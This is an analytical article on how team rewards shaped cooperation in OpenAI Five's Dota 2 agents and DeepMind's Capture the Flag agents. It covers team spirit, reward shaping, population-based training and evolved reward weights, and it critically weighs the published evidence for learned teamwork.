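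To make it workable, the researchers lengthened the time horizon from three minutes to an hour. A win forty minutes away then counts for about half its full value, so even the opening moves get some credit. The agent learned slowly but reached TrueSkill 155, about 50 points above the hand-coded opponent. After watching some of its games, the researchers thought that it played the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. This would be expected if late actions get credit for a win more reliably than early ones.

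So heroes can learn some teamwork without any individual reward. The experiment doesn't show how much of the slowdown came from sharing the reward among five heroes, because it also removed the frequent rewards, including shared ones such as those for towers. In an earlier trial, OpenAI also tried rewarding only wins and losses in the one-against-one version of Dota 2, where an agent has no teammates. Training was about ten times slower and partly stalled midway, and the agent reached a TrueSkill of 70, while the best one had reached 90. (The one-against-one ratings are on a separate scale, on which 70 was about semi-professional level.) Rare rewards were therefore enough to cause a severe slowdown even without teammates, so the slow progress of the five-hero agent is weak evidence against team reward itself.

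### The Divine Rapier problem

Rerun's heroes also lost both reward and TrueSkill as they began to use Divine Rapier, a problem the original run had avoided. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops to the ground when its carrier dies, and any hero on either team can then pick it up. OpenAI repeated the experiment with the item banned, and TrueSkill continued to rise.

Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit made the difference. In the original run, τ was already 1 when the item was added, while Rerun had the item from the start, when τ was 0.3. They suggest that an item that can change hands easily makes rewards more erratic, which may keep the network from learning to make the reliable reward predictions that the training algorithm requires.

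The reward formula gives this guess some support. Suppose that carrying a Rapier brings any hero an extra Solo reward of $s$ over some stretch of the game. If the carrier dies and a teammate picks the item up, the carrier's final reward over such a stretch falls by

$$(1-\tau)s$$

and if an opponent picks it up, it falls by

$$(1.2-0.8\tau)s$$

because the carrier loses its own share and the opponents' average also rises by $s/5$. At τ = 0.3, these losses are $0.7s$ and $0.96s$. At τ = 1, a teammate's picking it up costs the carrier nothing, and an opponent's costs $0.4s$. A high team spirit thus removes one source of erratic reward completely and reduces the other.

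But there are other explanations. By late November 2018, the original heroes had been training for five months and may have been good enough to avoid dying with Rapier, whereas Rerun's heroes met it as beginners. OpenAI also tried, whenever possible, to introduce new game features in a growing share of training games, which would have given the original heroes time to adjust. The comparison with the item banned shows that Rapier harmed Rerun. To find out whether team spirit was responsible, OpenAI would have had to introduce the item to equally skilled agents at different values of τ.

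## Selfish play, roles and teamwork in OpenAI Five

Skill ratings measure how often a team wins, and a team can win many games without its members helping each other much. Most of the evidence on how OpenAI Five's heroes treated their teammates comes from engineers, human opponents and commentators who watched them play.

### Kill stealing

The best-known account of selfish play is *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* (Gershgorn, 2018), published on the news site Quartz on June 25, 2018, the day OpenAI announced the system. Gershgorn wrote that OpenAI at first had each bot do as well as it could on its own, so the bots learned to act selfishly and steal kills from each other. He wrote that they soon began to work together after OpenAI increased team spirit (τ). Brooke Chan, an OpenAI engineer, told him that the bots "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another".

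A hero steals a kill when it lands the final blow on an enemy hero that a teammate has nearly killed. If the final blow adds $v$ to the raw reward of whichever hero lands it, stealing the kill raises a hero's own final reward by $(1-\tau)v$, where τ is team spirit. The hero gains all of $v$ at τ = 0, 70% of it at τ = 0.3 and nothing at τ = 1. The enemy dies either way, so the theft itself does the team little harm. Most of the harm would come from what heroes do to get the final blow, such as holding back until the enemy is almost dead.

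So the story is plausible, but the evidence for it is testimony rather than measurement. Gershgorn paraphrases the remark about stealing instead of quoting it. Stockhead's *Bill Gates hails huge milestone for AI as bot team beats humans* quotes another OpenAI engineer, Christy Dennison, as saying that the bots "start out completely selfish" until the team tunes the knob, but she may have been describing the starting value of τ rather than how the bots played. Neither article gives the number of stolen kills or the level of team spirit at which the stealing stopped.

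Timing is also a problem, because in a run where team spirit rises during training, the heroes with the lowest team spirit are also the least skilled. Five beginners who all attack the weakest enemy in reach will often take kills from each other, whatever their rewards. The ablation with five fixed values of τ could have separated the effects of skill and team spirit, because it allowed a comparison of equally skilled agents. However, Berner's team published only the skill ratings from those runs, with no counts of kills or rescues.

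### Five heroes on one lane

Three paths called lanes connect the two bases, and most fighting happens on them. At one stage, Berner and colleagues noticed that the heroes tended to stay together in a single lane and fight anyone who approached. They call this a large *local minimum*, meaning a way of playing that beats anything similar to it but loses to something quite different. This earned the group more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because it gave up the gold and experience in the other two lanes.

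Training could get stuck with all five heroes moving together because, in self-play, both teams would have the same habit, and a hero that went off to collect gold would leave four teammates to face five opponents. Spreading out helps only if the heroes can already survive alone and several of them do it in the same game. The heroes had failed to divide the work, even though moving together may look like good teamwork. Low team spirit doesn't explain the habit, since selfish heroes in one lane compete for the same creeps and have good reason to spread out.

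OpenAI responded by randomly assigning each hero to some of the lanes at the start of each training game. Until a randomly chosen time, the hero lost reward whenever it was outside those lanes. The penalty was 0.15 points per second, so a hero lost more reward in three seconds in the wrong lane than it gained from a last hit. Each hero's input included all five heroes' lane assignments.

When Berner and colleagues later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found that the assignments helped little and concluded that the penalty may not have been necessary. They don't say whether heroes trained without it still crowded onto one lane. The heroes may have learned to spread out anyway, or crowding may have hurt them less than the engineers feared, at least at the skill levels the comparison reached. But the penalty stayed in the reward table, so we can't credit team spirit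 alone for how the final agent spread its heroes over the map.

Later in training, moving as five became a strength. In 2018, OpenAI described the order in which skills appeared. After several hours the heroes kept to lanes and collected gold, and after several days they moved between lanes to help each other. With further training they became good at the "5-hero push", in which the whole team attacks together. In the first game against the world champions, OG, in April 2019, OpenAI Five killed three opponents in a row at about 18 minutes, regrouped on the middle lane and advanced. This differed from the early habit in when the heroes grouped up, which a count of how often they stood together would not show.

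Human opponents found these attacks hard to stop. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018) covers a match that August against five strong players, most of them former professionals. Ten minutes into the first game, OpenAI Five led by 13 kills to 4. Fogged, one of the opponents, said human teams hesitate while they work out whether they are stronger, but the AI would attack at once and "wrap around behind you and kill you".

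Such testimony is good evidence that the attacks were fast and well timed, but weak evidence of what the heroes had learned. Another player, MoonMeander, was about to kill an enemy hero when the courier arrived just in time with a healing item, which the hero used instantly. He thought no human could have done it. The network chose to use the item, but hand-written rules controlled the courier that delivered it.

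### Predicting an attack a minute ahead

OpenAI also looked for signs of joint plans inside the network. Each hero's copy of the network has a memory, a long list of numbers that it updates at every step. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small additional networks, called decoders, to predict future events from this memory alone. For an event such as the destruction of a tower, the number that a decoder had to predict at step $t$ was

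$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\; x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 1 - 1/900$. The target is therefore 1 just before the event and shrinks the further away the event is. It is about 0.78 thirty seconds ahead and 0.47 ninety seconds ahead. OpenAI kept the training of these decoders from altering the rest of the network, so they could only read out information that was already there.

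Raiman and colleagues tested decoders from different stages of training on 1,000 self-play games. Predictions of the team's own attacks on buildings were best at around version 10,000 of the network, while predictions of the opponents' attacks kept improving until training ended at version 56,000. They conclude that the agent plans such attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

The two games against OG illustrate this. In the first, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. By then they were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which began 29 seconds later. In the second game, they predicted an attack on another tower but stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

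Each hero predicted whether it would help destroy a given building. In the first game, Berner and colleagues found several buildings that all five heroes correctly predicted they would help destroy. For a few other buildings, one or two heroes did not predict that they would take part, and the replay shows those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. The predictions also followed changes during an attack. All five heroes attacked one of the middle towers, but just before it fell, a few opponents arrived to save it. Most of the heroes chased the opponents away from the tower, and those heroes' predictions dropped.

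These results show that the memory contains information about coming attacks, but that information needn't be a plan. A human spectator can also predict what five heroes will do if they are walking towards a tower at full health. Raiman and colleagues don't report training the same decoder on the current positions, health and so on, without the memory, to see whether it predicts attacks less well. They also don't change the memory to see whether the heroes then attack something else, which would be stronger evidence that the information guides their actions. The OG examples are selected moments from two games, with no figure for how often the predictions were wrong.

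### Who got the gold

Human Dota 2 teams usually divide their heroes into those that collect most of the gold and *supports*, which help the others and receive less. In June 2018, OpenAI noted that its system, unlike human teams, gave supports a lot of gold and experience early in the game, so the team's damage peaked sooner and it could win quickly. The final agent played more like humans. According to Berner and colleagues, as the agents improved, they began to concentrate resources on their strongest heroes. They also learned to avoid fights and collect gold when they were behind, whereas earlier versions relied on large group fights and could not recover if these went badly.

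Under the reward formula, this change would be expected as team spirit rose, because a hero then loses less of its own reward by leaving a last hit to a stronger teammate. But the time horizon also grew during the run. The benefits of concentrating gold on a strong hero come late, so a longer horizon alone would make doing so more attractive, provided that heroes already shared some of the reward or the prospect of a win.

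Selfishness can also concentrate gold on one hero. If every hero tries to take every last hit, the one with the strongest attack will get most of them, and so most of the gold. A weaker hero leaving gold it could have taken would be better evidence of teamwork. Berner's team doesn't report how often that happened, or how unequal the heroes' gold was at different stages of training.

The heroes' roles differed more in wealth than in location on the map. Human players tend to assign each hero to an area and reassign it only occasionally, while OpenAI Five moved its heroes back and forth much more often.

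Some of the division of labour came from OpenAI's programmers. Berner and colleagues list the decisions that they left to hand-written rules, mostly for historical reasons:

| Decision | How the final system made it |
|---|---|
| Where to move, whom to attack, which spells and items to use | Learned |
| Where to place wards (items that reveal part of the map) | Learned |
| Which items to buy, and in what order | A fixed schedule for each hero, randomly varied in training |
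| Which abilities to improve first | A fixed schedule for each hero, randomly varied in training |
| Which heroes buy wards and other shared items | A rule based on each hero's predicted wealth rank |
| What the courier delivers and when | Rules |

Buying wards is a classic task of human supports, but in OpenAI Five a script decided which heroes did it. A decoder predicted how each hero would rank within its team, from first to fifth, in total resources collected by the end of the game. The script used this ranking to make the poorest heroes spend gold on items for the whole team, as human teams do. The network learned how to distribute wealth among the heroes, but programmers wrote the rule that tied this job to it. A viewer who saw a poor hero buying wards for its teammates could easily have mistaken the rule for learned self-sacrifice.

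The fixed item schedules also influence the heroes' roles, since items affect what a hero is good at. If a schedule gives one hero expensive weapons and another cheap healing items, extra gold will do more for the first hero, and a network that only maximizes the team's score can raise it by directing gold there. OpenAI's engineers called their standard schedules "carefully crafted". They published no comparison in which the heroes had to learn what to buy, so it is unknown how much of the specialization would have appeared without the schedules.

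### One network in five copies

The five copies of the network had the same parameters. They also received nearly the same input, because teammates in Dota 2 share what they can see. The inputs differed only in the indicator of which hero the copy controlled, the terrain around that hero, its previous action and a few details such as its distance from other units.

Using the same network for all five heroes can by itself produce coordination. Suppose two enemy towers are equally easy to attack, and an attack succeeds only if all five heroes choose the same tower. Five agents that learned separately might each have a different preference. Five copies of one network, given almost the same input, will tend to rank the towers in the same order and so choose the same one without communicating. The matching predictions in the OG game are therefore weaker evidence of agreement, because they are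 nearly the same prediction made five times.

The final network also passed some information between the five copies. Before the processed input reached each copy's memory, the network replaced every number in the first quarter of that input with the largest value any copy had in the same position. This let a hero respond to inputs that only a teammate had, possibly including the teammate's previous action. The network did not combine the copies' memories, so this sharing was much more limited than a channel for sharing plans.

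Irpan had expected the heroes to need some communication, such as a report of each other's actions at every step, until he considered how much their inputs revealed about their teammates. By his 2018 argument, a hero could use those inputs to react to what a teammate had just done. The heroes also shared parameters, so a teammate's next action was likely to fit with the hero's own because the same function chose both.

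Shared parameters help heroes work together when every hero benefits from making the same choice, as in the tower example, but they don't give a hero a reason to accept a loss so that a teammate can gain more. Two copies of a network trained at τ = 0 may each be able to predict that the other will go for a last hit, and both will still go for it. The best evidence for an effect of team spirit would therefore be sacrifices that raise the team's reward and lower the hero's own. The evidence for such sacrifices is Chan's remark about saving one another, the trend towards concentrated resources, and the commentator Blitz's impression, quoted by OpenAI, that the system felt like "five selfless players". None of this is a measurement, and the concentration of resources has other possible causes.

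Training five separate networks with the same team spirit would show how much of the teamwork depends on shared parameters. Berner and colleagues report no such run. It would have taken a lot of compute, because each network would learn from only one hero's experience instead of all five.

### Humans as teammates

OpenAI Five has also played with human teammates. At the event where it beat OG, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played a game against Capitalist and ODPixel, with copies of OpenAI Five controlling the other three heroes on each side. OpenAI (2019) presented the game as evidence of "a rudimentary ability to be a teammate with humans". The agent had trained only with copies of itself, and the researchers were very surprised at how well it played with people. They had considered such a match for August 2018 but assumed it would need dedicated training.

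If the heroes can cooperate with humans, their teamwork doesn't depend entirely on every teammate running the same network. The exhibition game is only weak evidence that they can. Each side still had three copies that could coordinate with each other, and because both sides had the same mix, the result couldn't show whether mixed teams played well. OpenAI reported that its testers felt supported by the bots, learned from them and had fun, but it didn't report how much weaker a team became when humans of a given skill replaced some of the copies.

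Sheever's own account shows how hard such experiences are to interpret. She said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point" (Viper is one of the heroes), and that it had tried to help her because it assumed she knew what she was doing, when she didn't. This may have been the kind of sacrifice that high team spirit rewards, or Viper may have failed to adapt to a new teammate. It had trained only with teammates that fought as well as it did, so following one into a fight was usually sound, but the same habit would get it killed when a human teammate had misjudged the fight.

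According to Raiman and colleagues, the agents could communicate aspects of their plans to their human teammates during the cooperative game. This makes it easier for the humans to coordinate with the bots and may account for part of the feeling of support, but it doesn't help the bots understand the humans.

Many more people tried the same thing a few days later, when OpenAI let the public play with or against the system online from April 18 to 21, 2019. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports 18,689 participants in the cooperative mode and 15,019 in the competitive one. OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so everyone encountered the same version. This would have allowed a rough comparison of teams with different numbers of humans, but Berner and colleagues give results only for the competitive games, of which OpenAI Five won 99.4%.

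## Capture the Flag: evolved rewards and selection by individual rating

OpenAI's engineers set the balance between individual and team reward for their heroes and decided when to change it, whereas DeepMind left much of that decision to population-based training (PBT). Each of DeepMind's 30 Capture the Flag agents had its own table of rewards, which PBT altered according to whose teams won. Jaderberg and colleagues described the method in a 2018 preprint, and Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) published the work in *Science* as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. They named the agent FTW, short for "For The Win".

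### Two objectives

Learning happens on two levels. On the inner level, agent $p$ changes its policy $\pi_p$ by reinforcement learning to increase

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid \mathbf{w}_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ stands for the game event that the agent registers at step $t$, such as picking up a flag. (In OpenAI Five's formula, ρ meant a hero's raw reward.) The table $\mathbf{w}_p$ turns the event into a number, the agent's internal reward. The average is over random maps and the other three players in the match. Each agent learns to maximize its own internal reward, and the sum contains no term for winning.

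Winning comes in on the outer level, where PBT tries to increase

$$J_{\text{outer}}(\mathbf{w}_p, \phi_p \mid \boldsymbol{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{P}(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})\right]$$

The symbol $\phi_p$ stands for the agent's learning settings, such as its learning rate, and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ for the whole population, from which its teammate and opponents come. PBT uses trial and error to search for reward tables and settings that make a trained agent's team win as often as possible, because it has no formula for how a given weight affects the win rate.

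The two levels operate over very different time spans. The agents acted 15 times a second with a discount factor of 0.99, which gives a horizon of about seven seconds. A reward one minute away counts for roughly a hundredth of one percent of its value, so an agent learns to do useful things only if a reward soon follows. PBT selects agents by the results of whole matches, so it can favour a weight whose benefits appear minutes later. If guarding the base wins matches, for example, agents with a large reward for tagging intruders should spread, although none of them looks far enough ahead to connect a tag with the final score.

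In *Capture the Flag*, DeepMind's blog post on the *Science* paper, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) write that the agents learn "all from a single reinforcement signal per match", which is whether their team won. That accurately describes only the outer level, because on the inner level agents got frequent rewards for events that people had chosen in advance.

### The thirteen events

The table $\mathbf{w}$ has an entry for each of 13 events. The right-hand column gives the points that Quake III awards by default. DeepMind used these points as the reward for some of its comparison agents.

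| Event | Whose event | Starting sign | Quake III points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured the flag | Agent | + | 6 |
| Picked up the flag | Agent | + | 1 |
| Returned its own team's flag | Agent | + | 1 |
| Tagged an opponent who had the flag | Agent | + | 2 |
| Tagged an opponent without the flag | Agent | + | 1 |
| Got tagged while carrying the flag | Agent | − | 0 |
| Got tagged without the flag | Agent | − | 0 |
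| Captured the flag | Teammate | + | 5 |
| Picked up the flag | Teammate | + | 0 |
| Returned the flag | Teammate | + | 0 |
| Captured the flag | Opponents | − | 0 |
| Picked up the flag | Opponents | − | 0 |
| Returned the flag | Opponents | − | 0 |

In this system, the balance between an agent's own events and its teammate's works like team spirit (τ), but it can differ from event to event. In a team of two, OpenAI's formula would give a hero's own event a weight of $1-\tau/2$ and its teammate's a weight of $\tau/2$. Quake III gives 6 points for an agent's own capture and 5 for its teammate's, the same ratio as τ = 0.91. It gives 1 point for the agent's own pick-up and 0 for its teammate's, which corresponds to τ = 0. Evolved weights can also make a teammate's capture worth more to an agent than its own, which team spirit doesn't allow.

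When the opposing team captures a flag, the event registers for both teammates at once, so a penalty for it works much like a team reward, although the two agents may weight it differently. The list also includes what the teammate does with flags, but not the tags the teammate makes or suffers. An agent that saves its teammate by tagging a pursuer gets the same reward for the tag as it would if the teammate had never been in danger.

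DeepMind set each starting weight to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with the sign shown in the table and $\epsilon$ drawn at random between 0.1 and 10 on a logarithmic scale, so that values below 1 were as likely as values above it. Each agent had its own draw, but the supplement to the preprint is unclear about whether that was one number for the whole table or a separate number for each of the thirteen events. Every agent would have started out valuing its teammate's captures exactly as much as its own if there was only one number, while separate numbers would have left some agents nearly indifferent to their teammate's captures at the start and others nearly indifferent to their own.

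### From a match to a copy

Training ran in a continuous loop:

1. A program picks one agent at random and three others of similar skill, and splits the four into two teams. DeepMind had 1,920 such matches running at any time.
2. During the match, each agent's experience goes to its own learning program in pieces of 100 steps. The program converts events into internal reward and updates that agent's network. Teammates share neither networks nor rewards.
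3. The result of the match updates the ratings of the agents that played.
4. From time to time, PBT compares an agent with another member of the population and estimates how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
5. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the stronger one's network, reward table and learning settings. PBT then alters some of the inherited numbers and leaves the agent to learn for 1,000 games before it changes them again.

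Over its whole training an agent played about 450,000 games, which leaves room for at most 450 such changes.

Jaderberg and colleagues write that an agent copies another if its own estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%", but they probably meant that it copies an agent that would beat it at least 70% of the time. Read literally, the rule would have two equally good agents overwrite each other, since each has a 50% chance of winning. In their rating system, a 70% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of about 74 points.

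After copying, each inherited number had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%, except that one setting, the pace of the slower part of the agent's memory, got a fresh random value instead. If the 13 weights changed independently, about half of all copies kept the same reward table. Doubling a weight by mutation alone takes four increases, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

A change of 20% also can't turn a positive number into a negative one, so evolution could not reverse the decision by DeepMind's researchers that being tagged is bad and a teammate's capture is good. PBT could make an agent almost indifferent to its teammate, but it could not reward the agent for its teammate's failure.

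### A personal rating from team results

No agent wins a match alone, so PBT needs a way to get individual ratings from team results. With teammates' ratings (written $\psi$) added up, the Elo formula puts the chance that agents A and B beat C and D at

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(\psi_A+\psi_B-\psi_C-\psi_D)/400}}$$

The system chooses the ratings that make all observed results as probable as possible, with a draw counting as half a win.

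A single result can't reveal whether A or B deserves the credit, but changing partners can. Suppose A and B beat C and D 64% of the time, which means a gap of 100 points between the teams. With B and C swapped, A and C beat B and D, again 64% of the time. Adding the two gaps gives

$$(\psi_A+\psi_B-\psi_C-\psi_D)+(\psi_A+\psi_C-\psi_B-\psi_D)=2(\psi_A-\psi_D)$$

B and C cancel out, so A must be 100 points better than D. If A and B had always played together, the results would have determined only the sum of their ratings, so B could have been a free rider without anyone noticing. With changing partners, a free rider's rating falls because its teammates win more often without it.

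This assigns credit by match instead of by action. One win or loss gives very little information about a single player, but many matches together give much more. For example, if two agents are rated 74 points apart and have equally good teammates and opponents, the better one might win 60% of its matches and the other 50%. Over 1,000 matches, chance shifts a win rate by only about 1.6 percentage points, so PBT can detect the gap between 50% and 60%.

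Matchmaking mixes the agents. After picking the first agent, the program draws the other three from the rest of the population, favouring those that the first would beat about half the time. An agent it would beat 70% of the time is about half as likely to be drawn as an equally strong one, and an agent it would beat 90% of the time is about 6% as likely. The program then assigns teams at random, so each of the three has a one-in-three chance of becoming the first agent's teammate. An agent never plays alongside a copy of itself in training, although PBT's estimate in step 4 is for exactly that kind of team.

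### Selfish and helping agents: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to show what selection by team results can and can't do. Jaderberg and colleagues didn't classify their agents as selfish or helpful.

Suppose the population contains selfish agents (S), which always run for the enemy flag, and helping agents (H), which escort their teammate and rely on it to escort them. Teams form at random. Against a fixed set of opponents, two selfish agents win 40% of their matches, two helpers win 60%, and a mixed pair wins only 35%, because the selfish agent doesn't escort the helper in return. Both members of a team get the same result, so a selfish agent can do better or worse than agents in other matches, but not than its own partner.

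If a share $h$ of the population are helpers, the average win rates are

$$W_S = 0.40(1-h)+0.35h, \qquad W_H = 0.35(1-h)+0.60h$$

| Share of helpers | Selfish agents win | Helping agents win | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.5% | 37.5% | Selfish |
| 50% | 37.5% | 47.5% | Helping |

The two rates are equal when one agent in six is a helper. Above that share, helpers meet each other often enough to benefit from cooperating, and selection favours them. Below it, most of their partners don't help back, and selection favours selfish agents, even though a population of helpers would win 50% more matches than a population of selfish agents. Team results thus remove the advantage of exploiting a partner, but cooperation may still not spread when helpers are rare.

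The ratings would also mislead PBT when helpers are rare. Fitting the additive model to the 10% case rates selfish agents about 15 points above helpers, so PBT would estimate that two selfish agents beat two helpers 54% of the time. Judging by their win rates against the fixed opponents, the two helpers should actually win about 69% of these matches. The estimate is wrong because a sum of individual ratings can't represent a skill that shows only when both partners have it. A 15-point lead is too small to trigger copying, so the helpers wouldn't disappear at once, but they wouldn't spread either. Matching by skill would hardly help them find each other, since the ratings are so close that a helper would be almost as likely to meet any given selfish agent as any given helper.

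With other win rates, neither type takes over. Suppose S always attacks and H always defends. A pair of the same type lacks either a defender or an attacker, so suppose it wins only 45% of its matches, while a mixed pair wins 60%. The rarer type then does better because it more often gets a partner of the other type. If only a tenth of the agents are defenders, they win 58.5% of their matches and the attackers win 46.5%. This produces a rating gap of about 84 points, enough for some attackers to become copies of defenders. Copying stops once defenders make up about 15% of the population, because the gap is then below 74 points. PBT would therefore not change any mixture between about 15% and 85% defenders, except through the agents' further learning.

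Even in an equal mixture of attackers and defenders, random pairing puts an attacker with a defender only half the time, so the average win rate is 52.5% instead of the 60% the agents could achieve. An agent that watched its partner and took whichever role was free could win about 60% with either type, so selection in this example would favour it over both fixed types.

### If agents were ranked by their own points

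PBT could instead have ranked agents by the points they personally scored. Suppose, again as an illustration, that two selfish agents paired together score 10 points each per match, and two helpers paired together score 12 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish agent scores 14 and the helper 6.

A selfish agent then averages $10(1-h)+14h$ points and a helper $6(1-h)+12h$. The selfish agent scores higher at every value of $h$, by 4 points when helpers are very rare and by 2 when nearly every agent is a helper. Selection would remove the helpers from any starting mixture and leave a population that scores 10 points per agent instead of 12. There is no longer a tipping point at one in six, because a selfish agent now benefits from having more points than its partner.

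Another DeepMind experiment shows that this can happen with real learning agents. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of training with a population of 50 agents, five of which played together at a time, with no opposing teams. In the game Cleanup, agents got 1 point for each apple they collected, but apples stopped growing unless someone left the orchard to clean a polluted water source, which earned no points. In Harvest, apples grew back only where other apples remained nearby, so picking them all ruined the supply. A small network, whose parameters PBT altered, could add to an agent's reward depending on how well the other players had recently been doing, so it could have rewarded agents for each other's success.

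When each agent had its own such network and fitness was the agent's own score, random matching led to selfish rewards. The group's total score in Cleanup was near zero, no better than without the extra network, and Harvest improved only moderately. Wang and colleagues then gave all five players in a game the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total score. Agents learned to cooperate even under random matching, and the results were about as good as with an earlier hand-designed reward that penalized inequality.

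This supports the argument for judging rewards by team results, but it isn't a clean test. Wang and colleagues also made the five players share one reward network, so no player could have a more selfish reward than the others. They didn't test agents that keep separate rewards while PBT selects them by the group's score, which would be the closest match to Capture the Flag. Agents with separate networks and fitness based on their own scores also learned to cooperate, and did very well, when the matchmaking put recent cooperators together, so who plays with whom can matter as much as how PBT scores them.

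### How the weights evolved

Jaderberg and colleagues plot the relative size of three of the 13 weights over training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for the opposing team capturing a flag both doubled. Guarding the home base also became more common towards the end of training.

A plausible reason for the early emphasis is that beginners with a seven-second horizon need a reward for reaching the flag, because a capture is too far in the future to guide them. Once they can fetch flags reliably, that reward adds little, and winning depends more on stopping the other team. A fixed table of rewards would have to be a compromise between the two stages.

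The three curves don't show whether agents became more or less selfish, because none of the plotted weights is for a teammate's events. The growing penalty for captures by the opposing team is a move towards shared reward, because both teammates receive it. The individual reward for pick-ups shrank, but the reward for tagging, which is also individual, grew. Comparing the change with team spirit would require the ratio between the weights for a teammate's captures and for the agent's own.

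The curves also can't prove that the new weights were better. PBT copies a whole agent at once, so if an agent has an excellent network and a mediocre reward table, the table spreads with the network. Geneticists call this hitchhiking, and in a population of 30 it could easily move a weight by a factor of two. Training new agents from scratch, some with the final table and some with the starting one, would show whether the weights helped. But if the best weights change with skill, the final table might be poor for beginners, so a fair test would also train some agents on the whole schedule of weights.

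Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledge that PBT has trouble keeping a population diverse and that it is greedy, meaning it favours whatever wins now. If a reward table took 50,000 games to show a benefit, PBT might discard it before then.

### Evolved, hand-set and win-only rewards

DeepMind trained several simpler agents for comparison. The number of flags comes from a separate test called fetch, which is Capture the Flag without opponents. In fetch, two copies of the same agent played together on maps they had not seen before. None of the agents below had trained on fetch.

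| Agent | Reward | Other players in training | Memory | Flags per match in fetch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Final result only | Its own copies | Standard | Not listed |
| Self-play with shaping | Quake III points | Its own copies | Standard | 9 |
| PBT with shaping | Quake III points | Population | Standard | 14 |
| FTW without two-speed memory | Evolved | Population | Standard | 23 |
| FTW | Evolved | Population | Two-speed | 37 |

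The two-speed memory has one part that updates at every step and another that updates less often, which helps the agent act consistently over time.

In the main game, the full FTW agent reached an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, according to the chart in Jaderberg and colleagues' blog post. It passed the average human participant after about 100,000 games and strong human participants after about 180,000. The self-play agent trained with Quake III points levelled off below the strong humans. The gap between the two agents does not isolate the effect of evolved rewards, because FTW also trained with a population and had a better memory.

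The relevant comparison for evolved rewards is between PBT with shaping and FTW without the two-speed memory. Both trained in a population and had the same kind of network, but the first learned from Quake III points and the second from evolved reward weights. The second brought home 23 flags per match, compared with 14 for the first. Adding the two-speed memory raised the number by another 14, so the reward was not the largest source of improvement on this test. Fetch also measures only part of what the reward is for. Partners can do well in it by searching different parts of the maze, but they have no flag to defend and no opponents to protect each other from.

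Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of evolution. Quake III gives no points for seven of the 13 events, including everything the opponents do, whereas the evolved tables began with a weight for all 13. An agent trained with those starting weights fixed might also have beaten the one trained on Quake III's points, but DeepMind's comparisons don't include such a run. The advantage may therefore come partly from the researchers' longer list of events. Quake III's designers also chose their points for a scoreboard, not for training a learning algorithm, so carefully hand-tuned rewards might do better.

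The agent trained on results alone got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. It learned nothing, and its rating stayed near the 500 or so of an agent that acts at random. If this agent used the same discount factor as the others, the short horizon must have made this sparse reward much harder to learn from. Even thirty seconds before the end, the result would have been discounted to about 1% of its value, and at the start of the match to almost nothing. Agents also seldom capture a flag early in training, so many early matches probably ended in a scoreless draw, which gave no reward.

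OpenAI's heroes learned from wins and losses alone, but only after the researchers lengthened the heroes' horizon to an hour. DeepMind's failed run is therefore weak evidence that agents can't learn Capture the Flag from team reward alone. A run with a horizon as long as the five-minute match would be a much better test.

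## Capture the Flag: how the agents behaved as teammates

PBT selected DeepMind's agents for winning, which doesn't require them to help each other. Jaderberg and colleagues held a tournament to see how well the agents played with and against people, with 40 participants who had experience of first-person video games.

### The tournament

The participants came in five groups of eight. Each participant first played two games against Quake III's scripted bots, then seven games in teams of two. The organizers drew teammates and opponents at random from the other participants, the FTW agents and a version of FTW without the two-speed memory. Participants didn't know which players were agents and weren't allowed to communicate. Every game used a newly generated indoor map that neither people nor agents had seen.

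On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of FTW agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed pairs had a 5% chance of winning.

Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that agents can therefore cooperate with teammates they have never met, including humans. But having one very strong player on the team is enough to explain the result. Two equally good pairs would each win half their games, so replacing one agent with a person cut the chance of winning from 50% to 5%, a loss of about 510 Elo points. Replacing both agents would double the loss, giving a pair of people a 0.3% chance. With seven games for each of 40 people, the tournament could include at most 140 games between two people and two agents, so the formula predicts less than one human win. The mixed pairs did as well as we'd expect from adding the ratings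 of a strong and a weak player, whether or not the two helped each other.

In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Wojciech Czarnecki of DeepMind claimed that the agents "can adapt to teammates with arbitrary skills". Supporting this claim would require showing that an agent plays differently with a weak partner than with a strong one, and that the difference helps. The tournament results don't include such a comparison.

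### Two testers with time to practise

Tournament players had little time to get used to their partners. In a separate study, two professional games testers played together against a fixed pair of FTW agents and could talk freely. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. These percentages would fit as few as 16 games, with four wins and one draw, so the testers' true chance of winning could have been quite different from 25%.

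Those games took place on a new map each time. On a complicated map that stayed the same, the testers won consistently after six hours. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drew maps, and then told each other exactly when and where to move to avoid those routes. According to IEEE Spectrum, the *Science* article omitted this result, which appeared only in a supplementary document for the press. However, Jaderberg and colleagues had described it in their 2018 preprint.

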